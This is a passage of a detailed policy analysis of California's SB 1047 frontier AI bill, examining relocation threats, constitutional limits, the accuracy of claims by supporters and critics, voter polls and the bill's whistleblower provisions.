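It is less clear what connection to California would have been enough. Engineers in San Francisco often train models on chips in other states, as when OpenAI trained GPT-4 in Microsoft's data centres in Iowa. Several of the bill's duties also began before training. Suppose a company in Texas trains a covered model without a safety protocol, intending to sell it only in Texas, and a year later decides to offer it to Californians. It can test the model and add safeguards before that release, but it can no longer write a protocol before training. The bill did not specify whether such a company had broken the law, could comply late, or was exempt from that duty.

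### What moving would have achieved

| What the company does | Would the bill probably still have applied? |
| --- | --- |
| Incorporates in Nevada and changes nothing else | Yes |
| Moves its headquarters to Texas but keeps selling to Californians | Yes, at least for the duties tied to release |
| Trains models through a Texan subsidiary and sells them in California | Yes, if the subsidiary was a device to avoid liability |
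| Moves all its staff and blocks Californian customers | Probably not, unless its model did harm in California |
| Moves all its staff and publishes model weights for anyone to download | Unclear |

The bill addressed subsidiaries in a clause that neither side discussed much. It required a court to disregard the separation between affiliated companies and hold them jointly liable if they had arranged their structure "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and this would have frustrated the state's attempt to recover penalties or damages.

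To avoid the bill by leaving, a company would therefore have had to give up its Californian customers. California has about 39 million of the country's 340 million people, so if a company had American sales of $5 billion a year, spread in proportion to population, it would have lost roughly $570 million a year in sales. Audits and paperwork would have cost far less. A company that feared a huge damages award might still have considered leaving, but that would not have protected it from negligence suits in other states.

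Companies do sometimes withhold products because of a law. In 2018 Google offered a feature that matched selfies with famous paintings, but not in Illinois or Texas, which have strict laws on biometric data. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada in 2023 rather than pay publishers, and in July 2024 it said it would not release its next multimodal models in the European Union. Lofgren's second prediction was therefore more plausible than her first, though giving up a selfie feature in two states is a much smaller loss than giving up a company's main product in the largest state.

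### The constitutional limits

Some opponents argued that SB 1047 was unconstitutional because it interfered with commerce between states. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate that commerce, and courts have inferred from this a limit on the states, the dormant Commerce Clause, which mainly stops a state from favouring its own businesses over outsiders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law*, the Supreme Court has also at times struck down even-handed laws that in effect regulated conduct entirely outside a state.

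The leading recent case concerns a California law that banned the sale of certain pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in, wherever the farm was. Reason's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), an edited version of the opinion, records that producers from other states sued because the law interfered with how they preferred to do business. California imports almost all the pork it eats, so farms outside the state bore nearly all the cost of compliance.

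The producers lost 5–4, according to Constitutional Law Reporter (2023), which quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch's statement that companies selling in several states "must normally comply with the laws of those various States". The producers, who did not allege discrimination, asked the Court to treat a law's practical effects in other states as a reason to strike it down, and the Court refused.

They also argued that the law's burden on interstate trade outweighed its benefits. That claim failed too, but six justices accepted that courts may still weigh burdens against benefits in some cases. In a challenge to SB 1047 on this ground, courts would have weighed the compliance costs of a few very large companies against the state's interest in preventing mass casualties. Most judges would probably have given that interest a lot of weight.

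SB 1047 resembles the pork law in making a sale in California depend on how the product was made, possibly in another state. The pork law regulates the size of a pig's stall, and SB 1047 would have required a developer to write a safety protocol before training a model it wanted to sell to Californians.

But the pork law applied only to sales within California, and SB 1047's text had no such limit. *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a memo from the industry group American Innovators Network, points out that the Court left some doubt about laws aimed at conduct wholly outside a state, especially conduct that does no harm inside it. A footnote in the opinion suggests that such laws might exceed a state's territorial authority even if they don't violate the Commerce Clause. California could have defended applying the bill to a Texan company selling chatbots in Los Angeles much more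 easily than applying it to the French company selling to French banks. A court would most likely have avoided the problem by reading the bill narrowly.

### Why some might have gone anyway

The best case for the relocation claim does not depend on escaping the whole law.

A company that moved its safety researchers to Texas might have avoided some of the bill's whistleblower duties, because employment law usually depends on where people work. The enrolled text required developers to tell staff who worked on covered models about their whistleblower rights, to run an anonymous reporting process, and to share each report and the company's response with senior officers at least quarterly. Moving offices and executives out of the state would also have made it harder for a California court to enforce an order against the company.

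A founder who found SB 1047 acceptable might also have worried about the next bill, or about how state regulators would use the power to revise the computing thresholds every year. Someone deciding where to spend ten years building a company has reason to care about future rules, even if the company is far too small for SB 1047 to cover.

Founders could also have chosen to start their companies in New York or London, and no count of departures would have included them. Technology companies cluster around the people they want to hire, so such losses could grow over time. But the same clustering makes California hard to leave, and some of the state's other laws encourage it. In 1999 the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements had helped Silicon Valley outgrow its rival near Boston, because engineers could leave one company and join or start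 another.

### The reply that it was a bargaining move

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, another San Francisco laboratory that expected the bill to cover its models. Video Highlight's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on AI's Moat, Risk, and SB 1047*, a machine-written summary of an August 2024 podcast interview, reports that he regarded other companies' talk of leaving as a negotiating tactic rather than a real threat. He had found the original bill too strict but thought the amended one would do more good than harm.

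Amodei knew the industry, and his own company would have faced the same costs. But Anthropic had asked for many of the August amendments, and he could only infer the motives he attributed to his competitors.

OpenAI's record supports him to some extent. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI law and would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and it has since opened several offices in Europe. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because of opposition to the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. The next month the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said that he would not oppose the restructuring and that OpenAI had committed to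 staying in California.

A threat can be a bargaining move and still be partly sincere. Companies' warnings are persuasive because a few of them do leave.

### What happened after earlier laws

Wiener's comparison with the privacy law mostly holds up. *California online privacy legislation threatens tech success* (Dissent, 2017) quotes Adrian Covert of the Bay Area Council, a business group, calling an internet privacy bill misguided and predicting that it would do "more harm than good". In June 2018 lawmakers reused that bill's number, AB 375, for a much broader privacy law. *‘We Look Forward to Improvements.’ Big Tech Plans to Fight Back* (Meyer, 2018) describes an industry preparing to lobby for amendments before the law took effect in 2020. Companies that expected to leave would have had less reason to lobby. Google, Apple and Meta all kept their headquarters in the state.

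Covert warned of confusion and lost innovation, but did not quite predict that companies would leave. Also, the privacy law dealt with how companies handled Californians' data, whereas SB 1047 would have imposed duties on how a company made its main product.

Other technology companies did move their headquarters to Texas, including Oracle and Hewlett Packard Enterprise in 2020 and Tesla in 2021, but none of them blamed the privacy law. Tesla did not leave California entirely, and in 2023 it made Palo Alto its global engineering headquarters. When Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that SpaceX and X would move to Texas, he did blame a California law, on what schools may tell parents about a child's gender identity. He endorsed SB 1047 the following month.

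The clearest case of a company moving AI work to avoid a Californian rule is Uber's. In December 2016 it began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit the state required. When the state revoked the cars' registrations, Uber trucked them to Arizona, whose governor had invited the company. Moving worked because the permit rule applied only to cars on Californian roads, and Uber could test just as well in another state without losing customers. By March 2017 it had obtained a permit and was testing in California again.

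### SB 53 as a partial test

Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes SB 53, California's later law on frontier AI, as more limited than SB 1047 and reports that it took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to *What They Are Saying* from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The law does not require companies to hire outside auditors, build a shutdown capability or hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

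AI companies have not left California in large numbers. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed in San Francisco, and investors have kept putting money into the region. Crunchbase, which tracks investment, counted about $122 billion for AI companies in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2025, well over half the world total. But most of that money arrived before Newsom signed SB 53, so it mainly shows that the prospect of such a law did not deter investors.

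This is weak evidence about SB 1047, because even someone who expected that bill to drive companies out would not have expected the lighter SB 53 to do so. Suppose that person thought SB 53 had a 10% chance of making a major laboratory leave within a year, while a sceptic put the chance at 1%. An observer who initially considered the two views equally likely, and then saw no major laboratory leave that year, should lower their confidence in the first view only from 50% to about 48%.

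AI companies had other reasons to stay. OpenAI had made its promise to Bonta. Other states had also begun to regulate AI. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, names New York and Illinois as states with strong frontier AI safety laws. The Trump administration was also trying to replace state AI laws with a national policy, so a company that disliked SB 53 could reasonably wait to see whether the law survived.

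A company's departure would also have been hard to attribute to the bill. Around the start of 2026, news reports described Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, moving some of their business interests out of California. The reports linked this to a proposed state tax on billionaires, not to AI regulation.

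## Claims by supporters that went further than the text

Wiener told companies that SB 1047 applied only to those "doing business in California", but the text contained no such limit. He and his allies made several other claims that did not match the bill, most of which made it sound milder than it was.

### What companies had already promised

On 28 August 2024, the day of the Assembly vote, Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted him as saying that the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". According to CalMatters (2024), he said the bill was meant to codify safety testing that companies had agreed to with President Biden and the leaders of other countries. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, quoted him as saying "we're simply requiring these labs to perform the safety testing" they had promised.

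In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House, and others joined later. In May 2024 sixteen companies, including those four and xAI, made a second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. xAI had not signed the White House commitments.

| Duty in the enrolled text | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
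| Test for dangerous abilities before release | Yes, with outside testers | Yes |
| Secure the model against theft | Yes, for unreleased weights | Yes, for unreleased weights |
| Publish a safety protocol | No; a report on each major new model | Yes |
| Hold back a model that is too dangerous | No | Yes, by limits the company sets |
| Be able to shut the model down | No | No |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | No | No; explain what role outsiders play, if any |
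| Report incidents to the state within 72 hours | Share information about risks, with no deadline | Share details with governments, with no deadline |
| Send the state a signed statement every year | No | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | No | No |

The narrow claim that the leading companies had promised to test their models was true. The Seoul promises went further than many critics of the bill acknowledged, because the companies agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within certain limits. But each company would choose its own limits, whereas under SB 1047 a court could have decided whether a risk was unreasonable.

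The broader claim was only about half right. Neither set of promises included a shutdown capability, a yearly audit, a signed statement or protection for whistleblowers, so no version of the bill "simply" codified them. The Seoul promises also came three months after Wiener introduced the bill in February, so the original text could not have codified them.

Wiener was more exact when he wrote at greater length. He wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the bill turned "these and other important safety requirements" into law. He claimed only, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that the duties to test for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks "comport with" the companies' commitments. His August press release also listed the whistleblower rules a few paragraphs below the quotation.

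"Codifies" also understates the effect of turning a promise into law, since a company that broke a promise to the White House could be embarrassed, but one that violated SB 1047 could have been sued. Wiener argued in July that voluntary commitments could change when companies got new leaders or faced more competition. That is a good reason to make the commitments binding, and also why a company could sincerely make them and still oppose the bill.

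### Lawsuits, fines and bans

The clearest factual error by a supporter is in Wiener's July letter to the investors. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". This was false of every version of the bill. The California Legislature's committee analysis of the text then in print describes injunctions as available for an imminent risk and mentions no harm requirement for fines. The August amendments added a harm requirement for fines, but a single injury could have been enough to meet it.

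Wiener had been more accurate six weeks earlier, on 20 May, when he told developers in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) that the Attorney General could stop a company from releasing a model that posed an imminent threat. His July sentence described the whole of the bill's liability, and many founders would have taken it that way, although it is easier to defend as a comparison with ordinary negligence suits, which do require a loss.

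The same passage called that liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law". It was narrower, since it applied to few developers and only one official could sue under it. But the bill as passed by the Legislature made its duties "cumulative" with those in other laws, so a covered developer would have faced both. On a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Wiener said it was inaccurate that the bill would impose a significant risk of liability that did not already exist. Whether the added risk was significant is a matter of opinion, but some of it was new.

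In the May letter, Wiener called the fines "extremely modest except in the case of repeated, flagrant, malicious behavior". He was wrong about when larger fines applied, because a later violation could triple the maximum even if it was neither flagrant nor malicious. The maximum for a first violation, about $20 million, might well seem modest to a company with billions in revenue.

Wiener also wrote in his May letter that SB 1047 "doesn't ban training or deployment of any models", with no indication that the bill restricted both under some conditions. The text at the time required developers to "refrain from initiating training" if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm, and it had a similar rule for release. Wiener could have argued that the bill banned no model by name or size. The Assembly committee later noted that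 "refrain" might only mean trying not to release a model, and replaced the word with a plain prohibition.

### "Light touch" and "bare minimum"

Wiener called the bill "light touch" in May, July and August. The phrase is a value judgement, but in May he supported it by pointing out that he had rejected three stricter ideas: making developers automatically liable for damage, requiring a state licence to release a model, and letting members of the public sue under the bill. No version of the bill included any of them.

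The Assembly committee wrote on 18 June that SB 1047 created no "state-sponsored licensing regime", but its own amendments would have required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. Wiener was literally right on 1 July that developers did not need permission "from the government", because a private firm would have issued the certificate. A critic could still reasonably have called this a licence in all but name. By 3 July the accreditation scheme was gone from the bill, and under the enrolled text auditors would have reported on a company's compliance but could not have blocked a release.

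On 7 August 2024, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with Lawrence Lessig, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology" in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*.

Most of the facts they gave were correct. The bill had no licensing scheme and no strict liability, and it relied largely on companies' own risk assessments, although the July text also required outside audits from 2028. They said companies had promised "many" of the bill's safety measures, which was a more careful claim than Wiener's. They also wrote that AI systems that could pose catastrophic risks faced fewer regulations than hairdressers. There is no agreed way to count regulations, but California does license hairdressers, and the bill would not have required AI developers to be licensed.

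Supporters claimed that SB 1047 was "less restrictive than similar AI regulations in Europe and China", while NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) claimed that some of the bill's requirements "exceed even those of the EU AI Act". Both statements are accurate. The EU's law also regulates AI in areas such as hiring and policing, and its strictest rules for general-purpose models start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide revenue under the EU's law. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, that is $150 million, compared with $20 million under SB 1047 for a first violation involving a $200 million model. But the EU's law does not require those developers to build a shutdown capability or hire an auditor every year. China requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before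 release, which is stricter than anything in SB 1047.

"Bare minimum" is an opinion about how much regulation is enough, so the bill's text cannot prove it true or false. Bengio repeated the phrase in his article of 15 August, the day Wiener announced that he would remove the Frontier Model Division and most fines for violations that had caused no harm. If the July text was the minimum that could work, the August text was too weak. The academics could have answered that the removed provisions were not essential, or that a weakened bill was still better than none.

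Supporters did not always agree on how strong the bill was. The release in which Wiener called it "light touch" also quotes Hinton, who praised its "very sensible approach" and wanted "legislation with real teeth". Both descriptions can be true, since a law can require little of companies and still punish violations severely, but together they might have confused an undecided legislator.

### Startups and open source

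Wiener's assurances to startups became firmer as the bill changed. In May he wrote that it did not apply to "the vast majority of startups", and admitted that people had raised good-faith concerns about its effect on smaller developers. Shortly before he added the $100 million test, Transformer's *Wiener* reported that he had described his intent to an interviewer by saying "we're not looking to cover startups". By 11 August he was telling Lofgren that the bill "does not apply to startups or smaller companies". This was nearly always true in practice, but the bill exempted companies that spent too little, whether or not they were startups. Bengio and his colleagues were more accurate when they wrote that the costs were out of reach for "all but the largest startups".

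When discussing open source in May, Wiener told developers that the shutdown rule applied only to models in the original developer's possession. The bill's text that day did not clearly contain that limit. In July he wrote that he believed the bill had "never required" developers to be able to shut down models outside their possession, and that he had amended it to make this "crystal clear".

He also became less cautious about the bill's wider effects. In a heading in the May letter, he called open source "largely protected", a fair summary, since developers would have stayed responsible for many modified versions of their models. In July he wrote that SB 1047 "does nothing to stifle the power of open source model development", stating a disputed forecast as fact.

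### Whistleblowers

Bengio and his colleagues strongly endorsed the bill's "robust whistleblower protections", and Wiener's office said the bill would "create" such protections for employees of frontier laboratories. Those employees already had some whistleblower protections, which neither Bengio's group nor Wiener's office mentioned.

The main existing whistleblower rule is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. As the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1221* (2025) summarises it, an employer may not stop employees from telling a government agency, or a manager with power over them, about something they have reasonable cause to believe breaks the law. The section also forbids retaliation. If SB 1047 had become law, breaking its safety rules would have violated state law, so section 1102.5 would have protected an engineer who reported skipped tests even if the bill had not mentioned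 whistleblowers.

The section does not help much when something is dangerous but legal. A group of current and former AI company employees argued in a June 2024 open letter that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because the law did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried them. The Assembly committee quoted the letter at the start of its analysis.

SB 1047 would have filled part of this gap. Under the enrolled text, employees could have told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". This would have mattered most for models that a company was still training or testing, since releasing a model that posed such a risk would usually have been illegal anyway. The provision would also have applied to a covered developer's smaller models.

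| Who tells whom | Section 1102.5 | SB 1047, enrolled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An employee tells the state that the company broke a safety law | Protected | Protected |
| An employee tells the state that a lawful, unreleased model is very dangerous | Usually not | Protected |
| An unpaid safety adviser tells the state the same thing | Usually not | Protected |
| An employee tells only a manager that a lawful model is dangerous | Usually not | Unclear |
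| An employee tells a newspaper | Not by this section | Not protected |

The fourth row shows a weakness that supporters rarely discussed. The bill's main rule against retaliation covered disclosures to the state. The bill also required an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates for the person who used it, but the channel was mainly for reports of lawbreaking, misleading statements or a failure to tell staff about known risks.

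For retaliation that would also have violated the Labor Code, the bill used the existing penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation. That is small for a company that can spend $100 million on computing, so "robust" somewhat overstates the penalty, though it fairly describes who was covered.

*Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections* (Broad-Cavanagh, 2024) presented the loss of the bill's whistleblower protections as a central part of the veto. The veto did block them, but Newsom gave other reasons for it, and he later signed whistleblower protections into law in SB 53.

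### What voters were asked

Supporters often said that the public was on their side. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that 77% of likely California voters "support SB 1047" in *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to the members of Congress who opposed the bill. The sponsors' press release after the veto, reproduced in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, listed "77% of California voters" as part of the coalition behind the bill.

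That figure comes from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Other polls gave very different results. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), conducted for the polling firm Bold Decision, found only 28% in favour. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that wants politicians to "act aggressively" to regulate AI, ran three polls in 2024: *SB 1047 Survey* in July, *Poll* in August, and *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* in September.

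| Pollster | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Support | Oppose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| David Binder Research | 18–22 May | 800 likely voters, by phone and online | 77% | Not given |
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians, online | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 voters, online | 65% | 25% |
| Bold Decision | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters, online | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI, with a critic of the bill | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters, online | 62% | 25% |

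The polling memos from David Binder Research and Bold Decision do not name a client. Wikipedia attributes the David Binder poll to the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation sponsored the bill, and the Bold Decision poll to the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it.

Without naming SB 1047, David Binder Research asked about a proposal to require California companies building "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" to test them before release. If a test showed that a system could cause a catastrophe, such as shutting down the power grid, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards", and the Attorney General could hold it accountable if it did not.

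This was a fair account of the bill's central duty, and the pollster had to describe SB 1047 because few voters had heard of it. But the description left out the shutdown rule, the Frontier Model Division, the certifications under penalty of perjury and every argument against the bill. The 77% had approved of part of SB 1047 in May, before three sets of major amendments, so Gandhi and the sponsors should not have counted them as supporters of the bill itself.

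In its July question, AIPI named the bill and gave arguments from both sides. It wrote that developers would have to "conduct safety tests" and would be liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". It did not mention that a company could be fined before any harm occurred. For the opposing case, AIPI included some real objections about innovation, small developers and open source, but it also described opponents as accusing supporters of "fear mongering", wording that opponents probably would not have chosen.

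The think tank AIPI described its 59% result as an "overwhelming majority" in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*. Later in the same survey, only 47% wanted their state legislators to vote for the bill, while 15% wanted a vote against it and 38% were not sure.

In August, AIPI asked voters about changes Anthropic had proposed. Voters preferred enforcing safety standards before any harm occurred to holding companies liable only after a catastrophe, by 69% to 17%. Wiener had told the investors that this early enforcement did not exist. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, claimed an "undeniable public mandate" for the version that technology companies had not influenced. But Wiener then accepted many of Anthropic's changes, and support was 62% in September, compared with 65% earlier, a difference well within the margins of error. Most respondents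 were probably reacting to the general idea rather than to the provisions Colson wanted to keep.

Bold Decision's question departed furthest from the text. It first told respondents that AI could create up to 11 million new jobs in California within five years, although the state had only about 18 million jobs outside farming at the time. It then described SB 1047 in three statements:

- The bill would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". The July text did create a Frontier Model Division, but developers only had to consider its guidance.
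- "Small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. Fines of that size were possible only for companies that had spent more than $100 million on a model, or had fine-tuned one on a huge scale.
- Those fines would follow if companies "don't implement orders from state bureaucrats". The Division had no power to give such orders, and only a court could impose a fine.

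The question then included the argument that companies might leave California, but no argument in favour of the bill. Even so, 28% supported it. *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill* (sl8, 2024) is a forum repost of an article whose headline calls this a "push poll". Strictly, a push poll is a campaign that contacts very large numbers of voters to change their minds while pretending to survey them. A sample of 1,005 is too small for that, so "a leading question" is more accurate.

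The September poll is the best of the five because Colson wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had criticised the bill since February. The main question mentioned safety protocols, audits, compliance statements, a new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General, and it described the opponents' concern about open source in their own terms. It left out the shutdown rule and the $100 million threshold, and it slightly overstated the board's role by saying that it would "regulate these AI models", when the board would only approve rules that another agency wrote. When AIPI listed well-known people and groups on each side, including Hinton and Elon Musk for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, the supporters' lead fell to 15 points (48% to 33%).

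Most Californians who read a reasonably fair description of SB 1047 therefore liked it. The polls are not evidence that they knew much about it beforehand or felt strongly about it.

### What the bill would have prevented

Supporters also made promises about the bill's effects. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, said in Wiener's August release that under SB 1047 the state "can prevent serious harm without compromising our ability to innovate". Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said more modestly that "we will be safer".

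Calvin's forecast is easier to defend, because the bill left companies to write their own protocols, choose their own tests and judge the results. No official had to approve a protocol before training began. Earlier texts required the Frontier Model Division to review developers' certifications every year. The enrolled text replaced those certifications with statements that the Attorney General's office did not have to assess.

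A weak protocol could therefore have gone unchallenged until an auditor, a whistleblower or a disaster drew attention to it. Companies would have had a reason to write a good protocol because a court might compare it with their rivals', but that would have helped less if every company's protocol was poor.

Bengio and his colleagues acknowledged that SB 1047 relied on self-assessment, but their analogy counts against that approach. They cited aircraft and medicines as technologies that industry and government had made safe, and blamed Boeing's failures on regulators who let the company regulate itself. American regulators approve aircraft designs and new drugs before companies can sell them. SB 1047 required no such approval, so the comparison supports a stronger law better than it supports this one.

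At the other extreme, Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that the bill "will not achieve its intended goals". That was also a forecast, and nobody can test either side's forecasts because the bill never took effect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, was more measured, writing that the August compromises had somewhat weakened its protections but that it was still the best light-touch bill anyone was likely to get.

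Supporters also disagreed about how close the danger was. Wiener wrote in May that even the most powerful models did not yet have the hazardous capabilities covered by the bill, and that the next generation probably would not either. Three months later Gandhi wrote that AI systems had "already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons". The evidence at the time was much weaker than Gandhi's statement implied. In a RAND experiment published in January 2024, teams planning a simulated biological attack did no better with a language model than with the internet alone.

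### How the errors on the two sides differed

Nobody has counted the false statements on each side, and a count would depend heavily on whether it treated a repeated claim as one error or many. Opponents' errors tended to overstate the bill's burdens, while supporters' errors tended to understate them.

Supporters more often left out parts of the bill than added to it, as when Wiener spoke of testing without mentioning audits. One exception was his claim that the state could sue only after a catastrophe, a limit on the state's power that the bill did not contain. Opponents' most serious errors were claims of penalties or duties that no version contained, such as jail for failing to foresee misuse.

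The likely consequences also differed. A founder who believed the claim about jail had reason to fear a law that would almost certainly never have applied to their company. A founder who believed Wiener's assurance about startups would have been misled only if the company grew large enough to train a covered model. The supporters' errors could have most hurt the largest developers, who could afford lawyers to read the bill, and legislators, who might have voted for a stricter law than they realised.

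Unlike his opponents, Wiener could also change the bill to match what he had said about it. In May, his description of the shutdown rule was at best a debatable reading of the text at the time. By 22 August, amendments that his critics had pushed for had made his description accurate.

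## Criticism aimed at text that had already been amended

The amendments that brought SB 1047 closer to Wiener's descriptions of it also made some of his critics' descriptions outdated. Someone who wrote about the 16 April text in early August had missed five later versions.

The table compares ten public statements with the latest version of the bill in print on the day each was made. Two of the statements came after the last large amendments. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) is a letter dated 27 August, and another coalition, led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024), or CalChamber, asked for a veto on 6 September.

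| Date (2024) | Critic | What they criticised | Text in force | Was it there? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | Dean Ball | A felony for being wrong about a model's safety | 7 February | Perjury clause, yes; that crime, never |
| 3 April | CalChamber | A shutdown duty that open models could not meet | 20 March | Yes, on a defensible reading |
| 19 June | Anjney Midha | A threshold that cheaper, more efficient models would soon cross | 5 June | No, removed on 5 June |
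| 21 June | Y Combinator | Jail for failing to anticipate misuse | 20 June | Perjury clause, yes; that crime, never |
| 6 August | Engine | Regulators' power to lower the fine-tuning threshold | 3 July | Yes |
| 6 August | Fei-Fei Li | A switch that could turn off downloaded models | 3 July | No, on the better reading |
| 7 August | Zoe Lofgren | A duty to follow guidance from industry and a federal agency | 3 July | No, only a duty to consider it |
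| 15 August | Eight members of Congress | Having to "certify certain outcomes" | 3 July | Partly; companies certified compliance |
| 27 August | R Street Institute coalition | Rules on developing models instead of on misusing them | 22 August | Yes |
| 6 September | California Chamber of Commerce coalition | "Unrealistic guarantees" | 3 September | No, the standard was reasonable care |

Midha, Li and Lofgren attacked wording that the Legislature had replaced two weeks to about two months earlier. Ball and Y Combinator had the right clause but misread it, so no amendment explains their mistake. These are prominent statements, not a random sample, so we can infer little about critics in general from the proportions.

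### Lofgren's letter to Wiener

Lofgren represents San Jose and was then the senior Democrat on the House science committee. She wrote to Wiener on 7 August, the day the Assembly Appropriations Committee put SB 1047 on its "suspense file", a list of costly bills that it decides on all at once. Her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, said that she rarely comments on state bills but had not expected this one to move so quickly.

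She wrote that tests and standards for AI safety were badly underdeveloped, yet that the bill required companies to "adhere to voluntary guidance" from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. That guidance did not yet exist, and she thought the bill's liability provisions were based on it.

Lofgren's sentence is close to the bill's February text, which required developers without an exemption to implement such guidance. By June the bill only required them to consider it, so her sentence was true only of an earlier version. She was nearly right that the guidance did not exist, since NIST had published a draft on the misuse of powerful models in July but had not finished it.

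Liability did not depend on the guidance either, since a developer could have considered NIST's advice, rejected it for good reasons and still complied. But Lofgren's underlying point still holds. Without agreed tests, neither a company nor a court could be sure what "reasonable assurance" required.

One of the August amendments then brought the bill slightly closer to her description. The final text required the Government Operations Agency to write binding rules for auditors that were consistent with NIST's guidance. These rules would not have bound developers, but a developer that ignored the guidance might have had more difficulty with its annual audit.

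Lofgren also wrote that developers would have to add "kill switches" that could turn off an AI system at any time, and that no entrepreneur would build a product on a system whose developer "could pull the plug". Li had made much the same argument in Fortune the day before. Both arguments were out of date, because the July text was better read as requiring no such switch for downloaded copies.

She predicted that companies would stop releasing open-source models because the bill would hold the original developer liable for other people's misuse. The bill punished developers only for breaching their own duties, though those duties included guarding against what others might do with modified copies. She cited a July report from another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them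 for now. That is a policy argument, which no amendment to the shutdown clause could have made outdated.

In the letter, Lofgren supported CalCompute and the whistleblower rules but urged the Legislature to set the whole bill aside for further study.

### The letter from eight members of Congress

On Thursday 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House wrote to Newsom urging him to veto the bill. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* described the letter as an unusual step into state politics. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) lists the others as Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa.

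They argued that nobody could expect developers to "completely control what end users do with their products", which no version of SB 1047 required. They also said developers could hardly "certify certain outcomes" without invading users' privacy. The July text required a company to certify that it had complied with its duties, not how its model would turn out. "Certify certain outcomes" better fits the positive safety determination in the earlier text.

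The privacy concern is more reasonable than the rest of the sentence. A company that has to guard against misuse has some reason to watch its customers more closely, and the amendments did not change that.

The members also repeated Lofgren's claims about NIST and about companies leaving California. Gandhi, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, replied the following week that the NIST claim was wrong because the bill did not require developers to follow NIST's guidance and because NIST had issued some in July. Gandhi was right about what the bill required but overlooked that the July document was a draft.

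Gandhi's reply to the members also uses the wrong version of the bill. It cites the "reasonable care" standard and the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, neither of which had been published when the members wrote, so it makes them look more careless than they were.

### Pelosi's statement

Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, represents San Francisco, Wiener's city. She issued her statement on 16 August, a day after Wiener announced the large amendments. According to a copy on Longterm Wiki, she wrote that many in Congress considered SB 1047 "well-intentioned but ill informed". She linked to Lofgren's letter to Wiener and the members' letter to Newsom in support.

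Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) quotes Pelosi's conclusion that the bill was "more harmful than helpful" to the goal of leading on AI while protecting consumers, data and intellectual property. Her judgement covers the whole bill, so it can't be checked against a particular clause, but her evidence can. It consisted largely of two letters about the July text, one of which misdescribed its treatment of guidance and shutdown.

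Many more people heard that Pelosi opposed the bill than read Lofgren's reasons. Pelosi still opposed it after the new text appeared, and KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* (2024) reported her continued objections after the Assembly vote.

### Between the announcement and the printed text

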